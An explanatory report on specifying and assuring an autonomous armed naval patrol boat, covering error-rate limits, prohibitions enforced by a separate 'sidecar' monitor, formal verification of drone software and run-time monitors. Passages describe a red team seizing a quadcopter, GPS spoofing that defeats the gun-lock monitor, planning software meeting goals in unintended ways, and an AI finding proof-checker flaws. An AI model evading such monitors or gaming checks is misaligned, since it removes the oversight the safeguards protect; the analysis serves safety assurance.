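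The next step is to write the operating envelope. For the patrol boat, this might be waves of up to 1.5 metres, visibility of at least 1 kilometre and no more than 20 vessels within 3 kilometres. The boat or its operator can measure each of these conditions. "Light traffic" would not work as a condition because nobody could tell exactly when traffic had stopped being light.

Defining the envelope correctly is hard even without an enemy. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about inspection robots, held with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, rail and shipping. Participants said it was a challenge to define the operating domain and its boundaries completely and correctly. They also wanted the safety argument to state its assumptions about the machine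 and its surroundings. A weapon's envelope must also cover jamming, decoys and other enemy action, and the enemy has good reason to attack just outside it. A programme manager could make any requirement easy to meet by limiting the envelope to a calm, empty sea at noon, but the weapon would then give the supply ship very little protection.

Inside the envelope, each important error needs a maximum rate. That limit depends heavily on how many chances the boat has to make the error. Suppose 200 civilian vessels a day pass through the zone. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the boat would fire on a civilian vessel every five days on average. If the navy expects to declare a zone on 30 days a year, the boat will encounter 60,000 civilian vessels in ten years. If the navy will accept an average of one such mistake in that time, the limit must be 1 in 60,000.

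Any limit on the error rate implies an acceptable number of mistaken attacks. Officials may dislike writing that number down, but doing so allows someone to object to it.

The requirement also needs a confidence level, because a boat with too high an error rate can pass a short trial by chance. At a 95% level, a boat whose true error rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Stricter limits and higher confidence both require more trials. A navy can reasonably ask for more confidence that the boat will not harm civilians than that it will return on schedule.

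The limit should hold separately for dusk and any other especially dangerous condition, so that a good average cannot hide a bad result.

### At the edge of the envelope and beyond it

A specification that covers only normal conditions leaves out those in which the boat is most likely to do harm. Regulators at the Manchester workshop wanted the safety argument to cover every mode of operation, including the fallback modes a robot enters after a failure.

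The boat should change its behaviour before visibility falls to the 1-kilometre limit. Its estimate of visibility might be wrong by 200 metres, so a rule that takes effect at exactly 1 kilometre could leave it operating in fog that is too thick. Engineers could add a margin by having the boat warn the operator at 1.5 kilometres and stop making recommendations at 1.2. A wider margin is safer but leaves fewer hours of useful patrol.

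Beyond the edge, the boat needs a fail-safe state, a condition it can enter and remain in with little danger to anyone. Two of the civilian robots that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe have simple ones. An underwater inspection robot surfaces if its battery runs low or a fault occurs, and a firefighting drone flies back or lands. The patrol boat's case is harder because it may drift into a shipping lane if it stops its engine, or hit someone if it keeps moving without radar. Moving slowly with lights and a horn is probably the best compromise.

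The gun and the engine therefore need different fail-safe states. Because a locked gun leaves the supply ship exposed, the ship's crew need an immediate alert so they can use their own lookouts and weapons.

### Negative requirements

So far, most of the requirements describe what the boat must do. A negative requirement states what a system must not do under any conditions. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that US military programmes need many more negative requirements. Fasano is a US Navy commander, and Silva is a civilian engineer who has worked on submarines for the navy.

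Their argument concerns emergent behaviour, which arises when the parts of a system interact with each other and their surroundings in ways that nobody programmed. Suppose the boat must save fuel, stay near the supply ship and watch passing traffic. Its planning software might meet all three aims by steering the boat close behind a ferry that passes the ship, since the boat uses less fuel in the ferry's wake. The boat would meet every requirement on the list, so no test would flag a problem, even though an armed machine would be following a few metres behind the ferry's passengers.

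Adding more positive requirements would not solve this, since nobody can list every strategy the software might find. A ban on following any civilian vessel within 100 metres would stop the behaviour whatever had caused it. The main advantage of a prohibition is that its writer does not have to predict why the boat would misbehave, though they still have to think of the harm.

Fasano and Silva would derive prohibitions from hazard and mission analyses, legal and ethical reviews, cyber threat assessments, and rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire). Their examples include forbidden types of target, restricted areas, limits on engagement authority, and an order to abort when sensors degrade. Each prohibition must be traceable to a specific danger or legal limit, and to the parts of the system and the tests that concern it.

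On the patrol boat, the hazard might be that the gun fires at an attacker near the edge of the zone and hits a yacht outside it. The prohibition is then that the boat must not fire if a round could land outside the zone. Engineers link this prohibition to the positioning system, the gun's aiming limits and a set of range trials. The navy records it in the formal list of requirements, so the manufacturer cannot quietly drop it. Whenever developers retrain the target-recognition software, testers repeat the trials. The prohibition stays the same even if the new software behaves differently.

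Fasano and Silva would also enforce the prohibitions with separate software, which they call a sidecar. The main software plans and carries out the mission, while the sidecar monitors its decisions and blocks any that would break a rule. Ideally, an independent authority would develop or certify the sidecar. A programme could give the work to a different contractor, so that the company trying to improve mission performance would not also control the limits on it. Fasano and Silva do not require a separate physical system, but if the main software and the sidecar ran on one computer, a single fault could disable both. The Manchester workshop asked for tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, which is a stricter and more useful condition.

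Fasano and Silva found several things missing from US practice:

- Policies call for reliable, governable and traceable AI, but do not give programmes a repeatable way to turn those principles into requirements and test criteria.
- Safety analyses often imply prohibited behaviour, but programmes rarely record it as formal requirements.
- Without formal prohibitions, no single authority is clearly responsible for maintaining the limits as the software changes.
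- Certification assumes stable software and predictable responses, so it fits poorly with models that developers keep retraining.

These findings come from public documents and earlier research, not from a survey of programmes, and classified projects may do better. Directive 3000.09 already requires testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, but it does not explain how to turn what they find into a requirement. Fasano and Silva applied their framework to a notional undersea surveillance vehicle, not to a real programme. The vehicle spends long periods out of contact and has no gun.

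Testing also cannot establish that a system will avoid a prohibited behaviour "under any conditions". Fasano and Silva propose verifying a prohibition with realistic scenarios, stress tests and deliberately introduced faults, but these show only that the behaviour did not occur under the conditions tested.

How well a separate safeguard can enforce a prohibition depends on what the prohibition refers to. "Must not fire outside the zone" depends on the boat's position and the direction of its gun, which simple instruments measure well, so a separate safeguard could enforce it however badly the main software performed. "Must not fire on a fishing boat" depends on recognising a fishing boat. If the safeguard uses the same camera as the main system and similar software, it may make the same mistake at the same moment. Such prohibitions are still worth writing, but the evidence that the system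 obeys them has to come from statistics on recognition errors.

### Constraints that a machine can read

Many prohibitions change from one mission to the next, so a contract cannot specify details such as the boundary and end time of a given night's no-fly zone. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have therefore worked on writing such limits into the mission orders. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues give no-fly zones, time limits and permission prerequisites as examples of constraints that would let people supervise a robot without constant communication.

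*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a project funded by the weapons manufacturer Raytheon, describes a three-step method. Planners first write the orders in a structured vocabulary that people and machines can read. Software then checks the orders for gaps and contradictions. Finally, the planners run the mission in simulation and revise the orders if it goes wrong.

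The design grew out of experience with two undersea robots. In the 1990s, the school's Phoenix vehicle used logic that imitated a submarine commander's reasoning. It worked at sea, but the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, used a much simpler scheme in which the mission moves between a limited number of phases. The researchers could check every possible sequence of outcomes and show that the missions worked as intended.

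The current version gives each phase three possible outcomes. Suppose the patrol boat's phase is "warn the approaching vessel". If the vessel turns away, the phase succeeds and the boat resumes its patrol. If the vessel keeps coming, the phase fails and the boat moves to the next step in its orders. If continuing would break a constraint, perhaps because a ferry has entered the line of fire, the outcome is an exception, so the boat holds its fire and calls the operator. A planner can draw the whole mission on one page. An automatic check could catch orders that require the operator's permission to fire but also impose radio silence.

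Orders also need conditions that end a task, or the boat might circle a suspicious buoy until its fuel runs out. Brutzman and colleagues suggest, as such conditions, a maximum number of attempts, a deadline, low power, equipment damage, danger to friendly forces and an overriding human command. They left the exact encoding of these conditions to future work.

They applied the method to four naval scenarios: recovering a sailor overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship from pirates, and responding to a decoy on a hospital ship. The decoy scenario is the most relevant to the patrol boat's zone function. In it, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship. In the first version, the machine senses, decides and acts without further checks, and it attacks the hospital ship, which would be a war crime. In the second version, the machine compares the signals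 with other information and needs human authorisation to use lethal force. It does not receive authorisation, so it reports the threat and searches for the real enemy.

This comparison is good evidence for the human check but offers little support for firing without one. Brutzman and colleagues allow a person to authorise force in advance as well as in real time. A commander who had authorised attacks on anything with a warship's signals would have approved the mistaken attack before the mission began. The researchers also designed the scenarios to illustrate features of their method, so the results do not show how often the method would prevent an error.

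The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* gives the project's long-term aim as showing that no technological limit prevents people from applying to robots the same kind of ethical constraints that already apply to humans. Checking orders for contradictions achieves less than that, because a consistent order can still rest on a false belief about which ship is the hospital ship. The method is most valuable for limits of place, time and permission, where the boat can reliably determine the facts.

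### Can anyone specify the difference between a fighter and a civilian?

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Critics of autonomous weapons object that no one can turn this duty into a specification, because the legal categories depend on a person's role, conduct and circumstances, not on appearance. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in hostilities and regains it afterwards, and a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection. A person's legal status can therefore change within minutes, even if they look the same.

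The objection applies to testing as well as design. Testers need a correct answer for every case to count errors, so an error rate of 1 in 600 is meaningless where people disagree about what counts as an error. Testers have a correct answer for a staged attack by navy volunteers, but not for a real crew whose status two competent lawyers would dispute.

One reply is to narrow the task, as the US exemptions for defensive weapons already do by allowing the machine to select materiel but not people. A weapon that intercepts missiles does not have to determine whether anyone is a civilian. Narrowing works much less well for the patrol boat, because the boat's targets have people aboard. The navy can still replace "attack enemy combatants" with a much narrower rule that engineers can test part by part: fire only on a vessel that enters the zone at more than 25 knots, keeps heading for the supply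 ship after two warnings and shows no sign of distress or surrender.

Another reply is to narrow the environment. Suppose the navy publishes a closure notice, marks the zone with lit buoys and sends a launch to turn back stray boats. Civilian traffic in the zone might then fall from 200 vessels a day to two. Over the same ten years, the boat would encounter 600 civilian vessels instead of 60,000, so the navy could meet its limit of one expected mistake with an error rate of 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 60,000, without any improvement to the boat's software.

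The Mitchell Institute (2024), a US air-power think tank that opposes a ban, argues that responsible design and control measures will allow autonomous weapons to comply with the law and even improve the ethical use of force. It also assumes experienced operators who know that law well. Its argument therefore depends on people making the legal judgement when they choose the place, time and rule, while the machine applies the rule. This division of labour is plausible, but it means that the machine's specification does not cover the whole legal duty.

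The list of questions from the Naval Postgraduate School suggests a comparative standard instead. One question is whether the machine can tell enemy combatants, friendly combatants and noncombatants apart at least as well as the non-autonomous alternative. A navy could show the same recordings to the boat and to experienced sailors, then compare their mistakes. The machine would not have to be perfect, since people also make mistakes. The navy would still need agreed answers, and tired sailors on a real night watch may perform very differently from volunteers in a quiet room.

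Narrowing is the most convincing of these replies, but it turns part of the legal problem into a validation problem. A lifeboat with a broken radio could satisfy every part of the rule even though its occupants intend no attack, just as pilot launches would be caught by a simple speed rule. Testers therefore need to count attacks on civilian vessels, not just breaches of the rule. If the trials leave out such cases, that count will be too low. Where civilians cannot leave and fighters mix with them, narrowing may be impossible, and the function would then have no acceptable envelope there.

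### Requirements for the patrol boat

The table below gives five requirements for each function, using the envelope above and the tiers that the US safety standard and weapons directive produce. The numbers are illustrative, and the hypothetical navy chose the confidence levels itself. The columns run from the least rigorous to the most rigorous.

| | Recommending targets | Navigating home | Engaging boats in the zone |
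|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier** | Index 2 | Index 1 | Index 1 and senior review |
| **Level of rigour** | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth; 90% confidence | The same analysis and tests, plus analysis of code; 95% confidence | The same as for navigation, plus trials against an opposing team that can change its tactics; 99% confidence |
| **Performance** | Recommend at least 95% of attacking boats before they come within 2 km of the supply ship | Reach the berth without help after at least 98% of patrols | Stop at least 80% of attacking boats before they come within 300 m of the ship, while the radio link works |
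| **Limit on errors** | Recommend no more than 1 in 50 civilian vessels, by day and at dusk separately | Pass within 50 m of another vessel in no more than 1 in 1,000 encounters | Fire on no more than 1 in 600 civilian vessels that enter the zone, by day and at dusk separately |
| **Prohibition** | Must not unlock the gun until the operator has approved that vessel | Must not unlock the gun | Must not fire if a round could land outside the zone, or after the zone's end time |
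| **Edge of the envelope** | Withdraw all recommendations and alert the operator when visibility falls to 1.2 km | Slow to 5 knots when visibility falls to 1.2 km | Hold fire and ask the operator when visibility falls to 1.2 km or more than 20 vessels are within 3 km |
| **Fail-safe state** | Label every vessel unknown if the camera or radar fails | Slow to 3 knots, show lights, sound the horn and call for a tow if radar or positioning fails | Lock the gun within five seconds of losing the operator's control, including through jamming or false signals |

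Recommending targets stays at index 2 only while the operator has independent safeguards. Without them, the navy should apply the stricter work and confidence level from the navigation column. The specification should also include requirements for the operator's display, since an approval is a weak safeguard if the screen is confusing.

Some requirements conflict. If engineers make the boat less likely to fire, it will spare more civilians but miss more attackers. One model, at one setting, must therefore meet both the 80% and the 1 in 600 limits. Otherwise, the manufacturer could demonstrate one setting that stops attackers and another that spares fishermen. The navy must also decide which requirement takes priority when two conflict. Here the fail-safe state takes priority over performance, so the 80% figure applies only while the link works. A commander who reads only the performance row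 would overestimate the protection.

Code analysis reveals little about a trained network, so evidence that the system meets the error limit in the last column has to come almost entirely from trials and simulation.

### Connecting requirements to claims

Different offices usually handle requirements like these. Safety engineers examine the steering, cyber specialists examine the radio, and lawyers examine the rules for firing. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that a system can pass each review and still have a serious weakness. Cyber testers may look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks mechanical reliability, and neither would notice that a pattern painted on a hull can make the camera mistake an attacker for a ferry.

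Their remedy is to bring all the evidence into one assurance case. They developed this approach at the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins laboratory. The top-level claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims. For the patrol boat, one might be that the zone function keeps attacks on civilian vessels below the stated limit. Trials, simulations and an analysis of how an enemy could fool the camera would support that claim.

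The process has three phases:

1. **Prepare for assurance.** Developers describe the need, the system, its users and its scope, including foreseeable misuse. They define the claims, choose the types of evidence that would support them, and decide how stakeholders will review and accept the case.
2. **Establish assurance.** Assessors plan and run tests or other studies, and developers fix the problems they find and check the fixes. They repeat the cycle until the relevant stakeholders accept the case for the top-level claim.
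3. **Maintain assurance.** After fielding, the responsible staff monitor the system, control changes to it, investigate incidents, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

An assurance plan connects the phases. It records the activities, responsibilities, schedule and resources. Before anyone fields the system, the plan also sets out how it will be monitored and reassessed. For the patrol boat, the plan should require someone to count the civilian vessels that enter the zone. If 20 arrive each day instead of two, a boat with the same error rate would average one mistaken attack a year instead of one in ten years, and its own performance data would not show the change.

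If "within its defined scope" means only within the operating envelope, the top-level claim does not cover what the boat does when fog rolls in or the link fails. The navy should define the scope to include the boat's behavior when it leaves the envelope, so that the edge and fail-safe requirements also support the claim.

Kapusta and colleagues deliberately avoid setting acceptable levels of performance or risk, prescribing test methods or assigning roles, and they acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply the process. They expect clear and consistent requirements to speed up fielding, but they do not report a trial of the process. A navy could follow every step and still choose a bad threshold. The patrol boat's limit of 1 in 600 rests on a decision to accept one mistaken attack in ten years, and the navy could have followed the same process after deciding to accept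 ten such attacks in that time.

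## Mathematical proof and run-time safety limits

Some of the patrol boat's requirements are absolute. For example, its gun must never fire if a round could land outside the declared zone. Trials cannot establish that it never will, but a mathematical proof can cover every case of a stated kind. However, the proof applies to a description of the boat, and the real boat may differ from it.

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that it meets the specification. To prove that the boat locks its gun within five seconds of losing the operator's signal, engineers would write down how the software runs, what they assume about the hardware, and what counts as a valid signal. They would then derive the five-second limit from those statements step by step, and a program called a proof checker would confirm each step. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in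 *The HACMS program*, stress that such a result applies only if the assumptions hold, and even then the guarantee may be weaker than the user needs. Here the proof would assume that the boat's clock keeps time and that the lock moves when commanded. It would cover jamming that wipes out the signal, but not an enemy who sends valid signals using stolen codes.

### The HACMS aircraft

In the 2010s, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to test whether formally verified software could keep hackers out of vehicles. Its aircraft researchers worked first on a hobbyist quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

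Before the vehicles were improved, a red team of professional hackers had six weeks to attack them, with full access to the documentation and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. While the quadcopter was in flight, the team instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, and proved three things about the result:

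- The software is memory safe, which rules out the many attacks that trick a program into reading or writing memory it should not touch.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks authentication.
- Any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter will eventually take effect at the motors.

The last property covers only messages that arrive, so jamming can still cut the operator off. The word "eventually" also sets no deadline, so the patrol boat's five-second rule would need a stronger property.

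The red team came back for another six weeks and could not break in. Cofer (2018) describes its members as "friendly adversaries" who reported problems for the developers to fix in the next version. They had the design documents, models, source code and finished programs, which is more than most enemies would have.

Real aircraft also contain a lot of unverified software. In the next phase, the researchers ran the mission computer on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that its designers had proved correct. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control over the processor. seL4 divided the computer into two sealed partitions, one for the verified security-critical code and one for ordinary Linux software that handled the camera. The researchers then gave the red team administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. The red team destroyed the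 camera software but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. It tried again on the Little Bird with two test pilots aboard and also failed. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in August 2021. Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that attackers at the conference also failed to hack it.

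The trials are strong evidence about remote hacking but much weaker evidence about other attacks. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access, but an enemy could board an uncrewed patrol boat. The partitions are still the most useful idea for the boat. Its makers could put the target-recognition software in one partition and the gun lock in another, so that a hacker who corrupted the first could not alter the second. Existing software may not need rewriting. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its unmodified mission software for a team of surveillance drones in a sealed virtual machine on seL4, and the software completed a simulated mission on real computing hardware.

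### The old objection of cost

For decades, the standard objection to formal verification was that it took too much expert labor. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues report that design and coding took two person-years and the proof took another 11, in addition to nine spent on research and tools. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 formal verification experts in the world.

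AI has undercut this objection. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and the work took only a few weeks.

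The researchers took existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each one into a statement about every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, an established proof checker, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the result is limited to 239 specified entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux, with single-threaded programs and a fixed amount of memory.

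Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid one, so it does not matter if a model invents nonsense along the way. The checker rejects flawed proofs from human experts and AI alike, however many the AI writes.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look stronger than it is, because most of the libraries' proofs show only that a program exits without crashing or misusing memory. A navigation library could meet that standard and still return the wrong position every time. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. AI can also help with proofs of this stronger kind. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports using AI to complete correctness proofs for cryptographic code already in production. *Announcing Zellic's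 and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux program, from start to finish, as it runs on an x86 processor. Because the proof applies to the finished program, it doesn't require trust in the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

A navy buying the patrol boat today could reasonably ask why its gun-lock software has not been mathematically proved correct. The software should be small, and a proof should no longer take a decade.

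### Where verified software still fails

Someone still has to write the right specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark of 161 programming problems with formal specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of them. An error of this kind would be easy to make on the patrol boat. Suppose the specification requires the gun to lock whenever the boat is outside the zone. Engineers could prove that the software obeys this rule, but a boat just inside the boundary could still fire at a yacht outside it.

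Bugs also survive in the assumptions a proof depends on. In 2011, the programming researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in compilers for the language C, after testing them with random programs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler that its developer had proved correct, but these were in an unverified section and in the description of the hardware. Testing that used six years of processor time found no such errors in the verified part. The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later example, a memory error beneath a verified version of the compression library zlib. The error was in the supporting software that runs programs written in Lean, a language for proofs and programs. The other bug, which let an attacker make the program unavailable, came from a missing specification, according to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026).

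A proof also depends on the checker being correct. The security firm Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that made it display a bogus proof as checked. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates the bug with a very short "proof" of a theorem that took mathematicians centuries to prove. Lean's developers have patched it. An AI that makes thousands of attempts at a proof is more likely than a person to find such a flaw by accident, so it would be sensible to run the finished proof for a gun lock through a second, independent checker.

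### Proofs about neural networks

The patrol boat recognises targets with a neural network, in which layers of simple units called neurons transform camera pixels into a label. The network's behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that training has set. Kapusta and colleagues note that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how such models behave. Researchers can nevertheless prove narrower facts about them. Most take the form

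∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ S

which means that for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) stays inside a safe set S.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose it slows the patrol boat when the boat points away from its course. The input x is the heading error, from −10 to 10 degrees, and the output y is the reduction in speed, in knots:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
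- y = 0.5h₁ + 0.3h₂

The boat steers badly at low speed, so engineers want to prove that the speed reduction never exceeds 6 knots. X is the set of heading errors from −10 to 10, and S is the set of speed reductions from 0 to 6 knots.

Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 10, so a quick estimate puts y at no more than 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 8. That is above the limit of 6, but it doesn't show whether y can actually exceed the limit, because the estimate lets both neurons reach 10 at once, which is impossible. The engineers therefore split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 5. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 3. The reduction is therefore never more than 5 knots for any of the infinitely many headings in the range. If the limit had been 4 knots, the same search would have found a counterexample, since an error of 9 degrees gives a reduction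 of 4.5 knots.

Each unsettled neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce more than a quadrillion. Verification tools tighten the estimates as far as possible and split into cases only where necessary. α,β-CROWN, which won the latest International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, combines these two steps on graphics processors.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the second-placed tool over two months. For problem sets that returned in 2026, the properties below follow the descriptions in *The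 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| What the network does | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a simplified quadcopter | 275 | The aircraft is stable throughout a given region of states |
| Labels small images, using a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
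| Estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Given sensor ranges produce an estimate in the expected range |
| Predicts flows in a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | The prediction breaks the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Labels photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

The organisers set problems of these sizes, but the tools did not necessarily solve them, and only 18 of the problems used the largest network. The properties to be proved also become less ambitious as the networks grow. A proof for the tiny controller can concern the stability of an aircraft, while one for a large image network concerns small changes to a picture. The transformer's designers made it shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Its two versions label only about 60% of unaltered images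 correctly, which is too low for a naval target recogniser.

Even in a small network, rounding can matter. Many tools calculate with exact numbers, while the boat's computer rounds them, so a result very close to a limit may differ between the proof and the machine. A proof that every rudder command is within limits also does not establish that 200 commands in a row will keep the boat off the rocks. Sasaki (2026) contrasts the competition's properties, which concern only a network's output, with closed-loop properties, which concern the movement of the system the network controls.

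For the zone function, the navy would most like to prove that the network never labels a fishing boat as an attacker. X would then be the set of all images of fishing boats, in every light and from every angle, and nobody can write that set down. Researchers instead take one photograph, x₀, that a person has labelled, and let X be all the images within a small distance ε of it:

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, the label of x is the label of x₀

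With ε at 1/255, each pixel can become brighter or darker by at most one step on the usual scale of 256 levels, which is too little for a person to notice. The proof shows that tampering within this limit cannot change the network's label. It does not cover spray on the lens or a quarter-turn by the fishing boat, which change thousands of pixels by far more. If the network had labelled the original photograph wrongly, the proof would show only that it gives the same wrong label to every image within the limit.

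### How a run-time monitor works

Nobody can prove enough about the complex software, so engineers can instead limit what it does. A run-time monitor is a simple, separately verified component that checks a complex controller's commands and overrides them when the system is about to cross a limit. Fasano and Silva's sidecar is one such monitor.

The arrangement has four parts. A complex controller proposes commands. It can be hand-written software, a trained network of the kind that has flown fighter jets in live trials, or an agentic system. A backup controller can perform only one or two safe manoeuvres, such as stopping. A monitor uses sensor readings to calculate where the proposed command could lead. A switch then passes either the complex controller's command or the backup's to the machinery.

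The switching condition depends on a set B of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. For a current state s and a proposed command u, let R(s, u) be every state the system could pass through before the next check, allowing for wind, delay and measurement error. The rule is:

- if every state in R(s, u) is in B, apply u;
- otherwise, apply the backup's command.

If the system starts in B, it stays there, because the first rule ensures that each approved command keeps it in B and the backup keeps it there the rest of the time. The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, so it holds even if that controller is hostile, and developers can retrain the controller without changing the proof.

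The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US F-16 fighters applies the same idea to a human pilot. A computer projects the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted by the last moment when a recovery would still avoid the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up. Acting so late keeps the system from interfering with legitimate low flying, but leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's measured position.

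In the final phase of HACMS, researchers gave the Little Bird helicopter a geofence, a monitor that overrides all other behaviour to keep an aircraft inside a set area. They proved that the software was correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the demonstration, neither malware loaded by a treacherous maintenance worker nor malware hidden in a camera could make the helicopter leave its zone. Industry is also applying such monitors to civilian robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a robot that inspects rooms containing radioactive material. Its ordinary control software works alongside a formally verified safety agent, which takes corrective action if the robot breaks a safety rule.

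### A monitor for the patrol boat's zone

On the patrol boat, the backup action is to lock the gun. Nobody can recall a round in flight, so the monitor has to act before the shot. It keeps the gun unlocked only while

D > r + e + vτ

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the measured distance to the zone's boundary, in whichever direction the gun could point before the lock engages that brings the boundary closest.
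- r is the furthest a round could travel in that time, including one that misses or skips off the water.
- e is the largest combined error in the boat's position and the gun's aim.
- v is the boat's greatest speed towards the boundary.
- τ is the longest delay between taking a measurement and locking the gun.

Suppose a round could travel 900 metres, the error is at most 50 metres, and the boat moves at up to 12 metres a second during a delay of 2.5 seconds. The right-hand side is then 900 + 50 + 30 = 980 metres. At a measured distance of 1,000 metres the gun stays unlocked, and at 980 it locks. A similar check on the clock locks the gun shortly before the zone's end time, so the last round lands in time.

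The calculation is short enough for engineers to verify completely. A separate partition would protect the monitor from the target-recognition software, but not from a power cut that shuts down the whole computer. The lock should therefore engage by itself when the monitor stops sending permission to fire.

The weak point is e, the assumed maximum error in the measured distance, which is 50 metres here. Suppose an enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, and the boat measures 1,000 metres to the boundary when the true distance is 800. The condition is met, so the gun stays unlocked, and a round could land 100 metres outside the zone. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover an error of 200 metres.

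Engineers could allow for an error of 200 metres, but the condition would then require 1,130 metres to the boundary, so a boat 1,000 metres away could not fire in that direction. A better option is to measure the position in a second way, such as with radar and the lit buoys that mark the zone, and to lock the gun when the two results disagree. To get past this check, the enemy would have to make both instruments give false positions that agree. Falsifying only one would still disarm the boat, as jamming its radio link does.

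Even perfect sensors would not prevent the most serious error, which is misidentifying a target. For example, the recognition software could label a trawler as an attacker when it is 400 metres from the patrol boat, well inside the zone. The monitor would leave the gun unlocked because the rounds would land inside the boundary. The gun could then kill the trawler's crew without the program crashing, misusing its memory or being hacked. Every proof would still hold, because the proofs cover coordinates, memory and messages, not the identity of the vessel.

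The monitor could catch this mistake if it also checked the measurable parts of the firing rule. The rule requires a speed above 25 knots, the trawler is moving at 8, and a radar separate from the camera can measure speed well. Checks like this reduce the number of civilian vessels the boat could attack by mistake, but some fast civilian craft would still be at risk, and only trials and simulation can show how often the boat would fire on them.

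## Simulation and the number of tests a claim needs

Testers can easily overestimate the patrol boat's reliability when they see no failures. The 200 gun-lock trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the lock fails less than about once in 67 attempts.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the boat makes a certain error with probability p in each trial, and no trial affects another. It gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, testers choose n so large that a boat with an error rate of p would get through at most 5% of the time:

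(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, n is 299 for an error rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. It is roughly 3 divided by the error rate, or 4.6 divided by the error rate at 99% confidence. A limit ten times stricter therefore needs about ten times as many trials, while going from 95% to 99% confidence needs only about 50% more.

If the boat makes one error, the testers need a longer trial. The probability of at most one error in n trials is

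(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

A boat with an error rate of 1 in 100 has a 5% chance of making at most one error in 473 trials. The testers have to decide in advance whether to allow that error. If they plan 299 trials with no errors allowed, see one error and then carry on to 473, the boat gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### What live trials can reach on the patrol boat

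The table applies the formula to the boat's requirements. It assumes that one boat can face 20 staged approaches a day in daylight but only five at dusk, because dusk is short. It also assumes that the boat makes one trip home a day and meets ten vessels on each trip.

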